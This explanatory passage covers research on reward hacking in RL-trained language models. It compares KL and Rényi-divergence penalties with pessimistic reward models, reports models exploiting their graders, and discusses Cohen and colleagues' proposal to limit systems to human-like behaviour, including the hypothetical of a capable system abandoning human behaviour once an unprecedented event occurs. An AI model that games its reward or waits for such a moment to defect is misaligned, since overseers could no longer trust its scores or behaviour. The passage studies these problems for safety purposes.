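Stronger penalties can stop a system from exploiting its score, but often by stopping it from learning. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model trained without a penalty exploited its grader 49.8% of the time under one kind of prompt. A strong KL penalty suppressed this but left the model's accuracy within three points of its starting value. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested penalties based on KL divergence and on a measure related to the Rényi divergence with α = 2. When the best policy was very different from the safe one, often no penalty strength prevented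 exploitation while still allowing the improvement. Both measures penalise any departure from the base policy, harmful or not.

It may therefore work better to make the scorer cautious. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that a KL penalty helped a great deal with an ordinary learned score. When the score was designed to avoid overrating unfamiliar answers, the model did better without the penalty, although it moved far from the base model.

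These experiments measured wrong answers and grader exploitation. They did not test whether a capable system would wait for an unprecedented event and then abandon human behaviour.

Online readers of Cohen and colleagues also objected that a system limited to what people would do can't do what people are unable to do. One argued that rewards extend to new situations better than behaviour does. People would reward an AI for winning at chess or curing malaria, even if no person would have tried the steps it took. Another doubted this, because anyone who can tell what deserves a reward in a new situation can probably also tell what normal behaviour would look like there. Cohen and colleagues accept that their remedy limits what the system can achieve, and offer it as a route to "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance".
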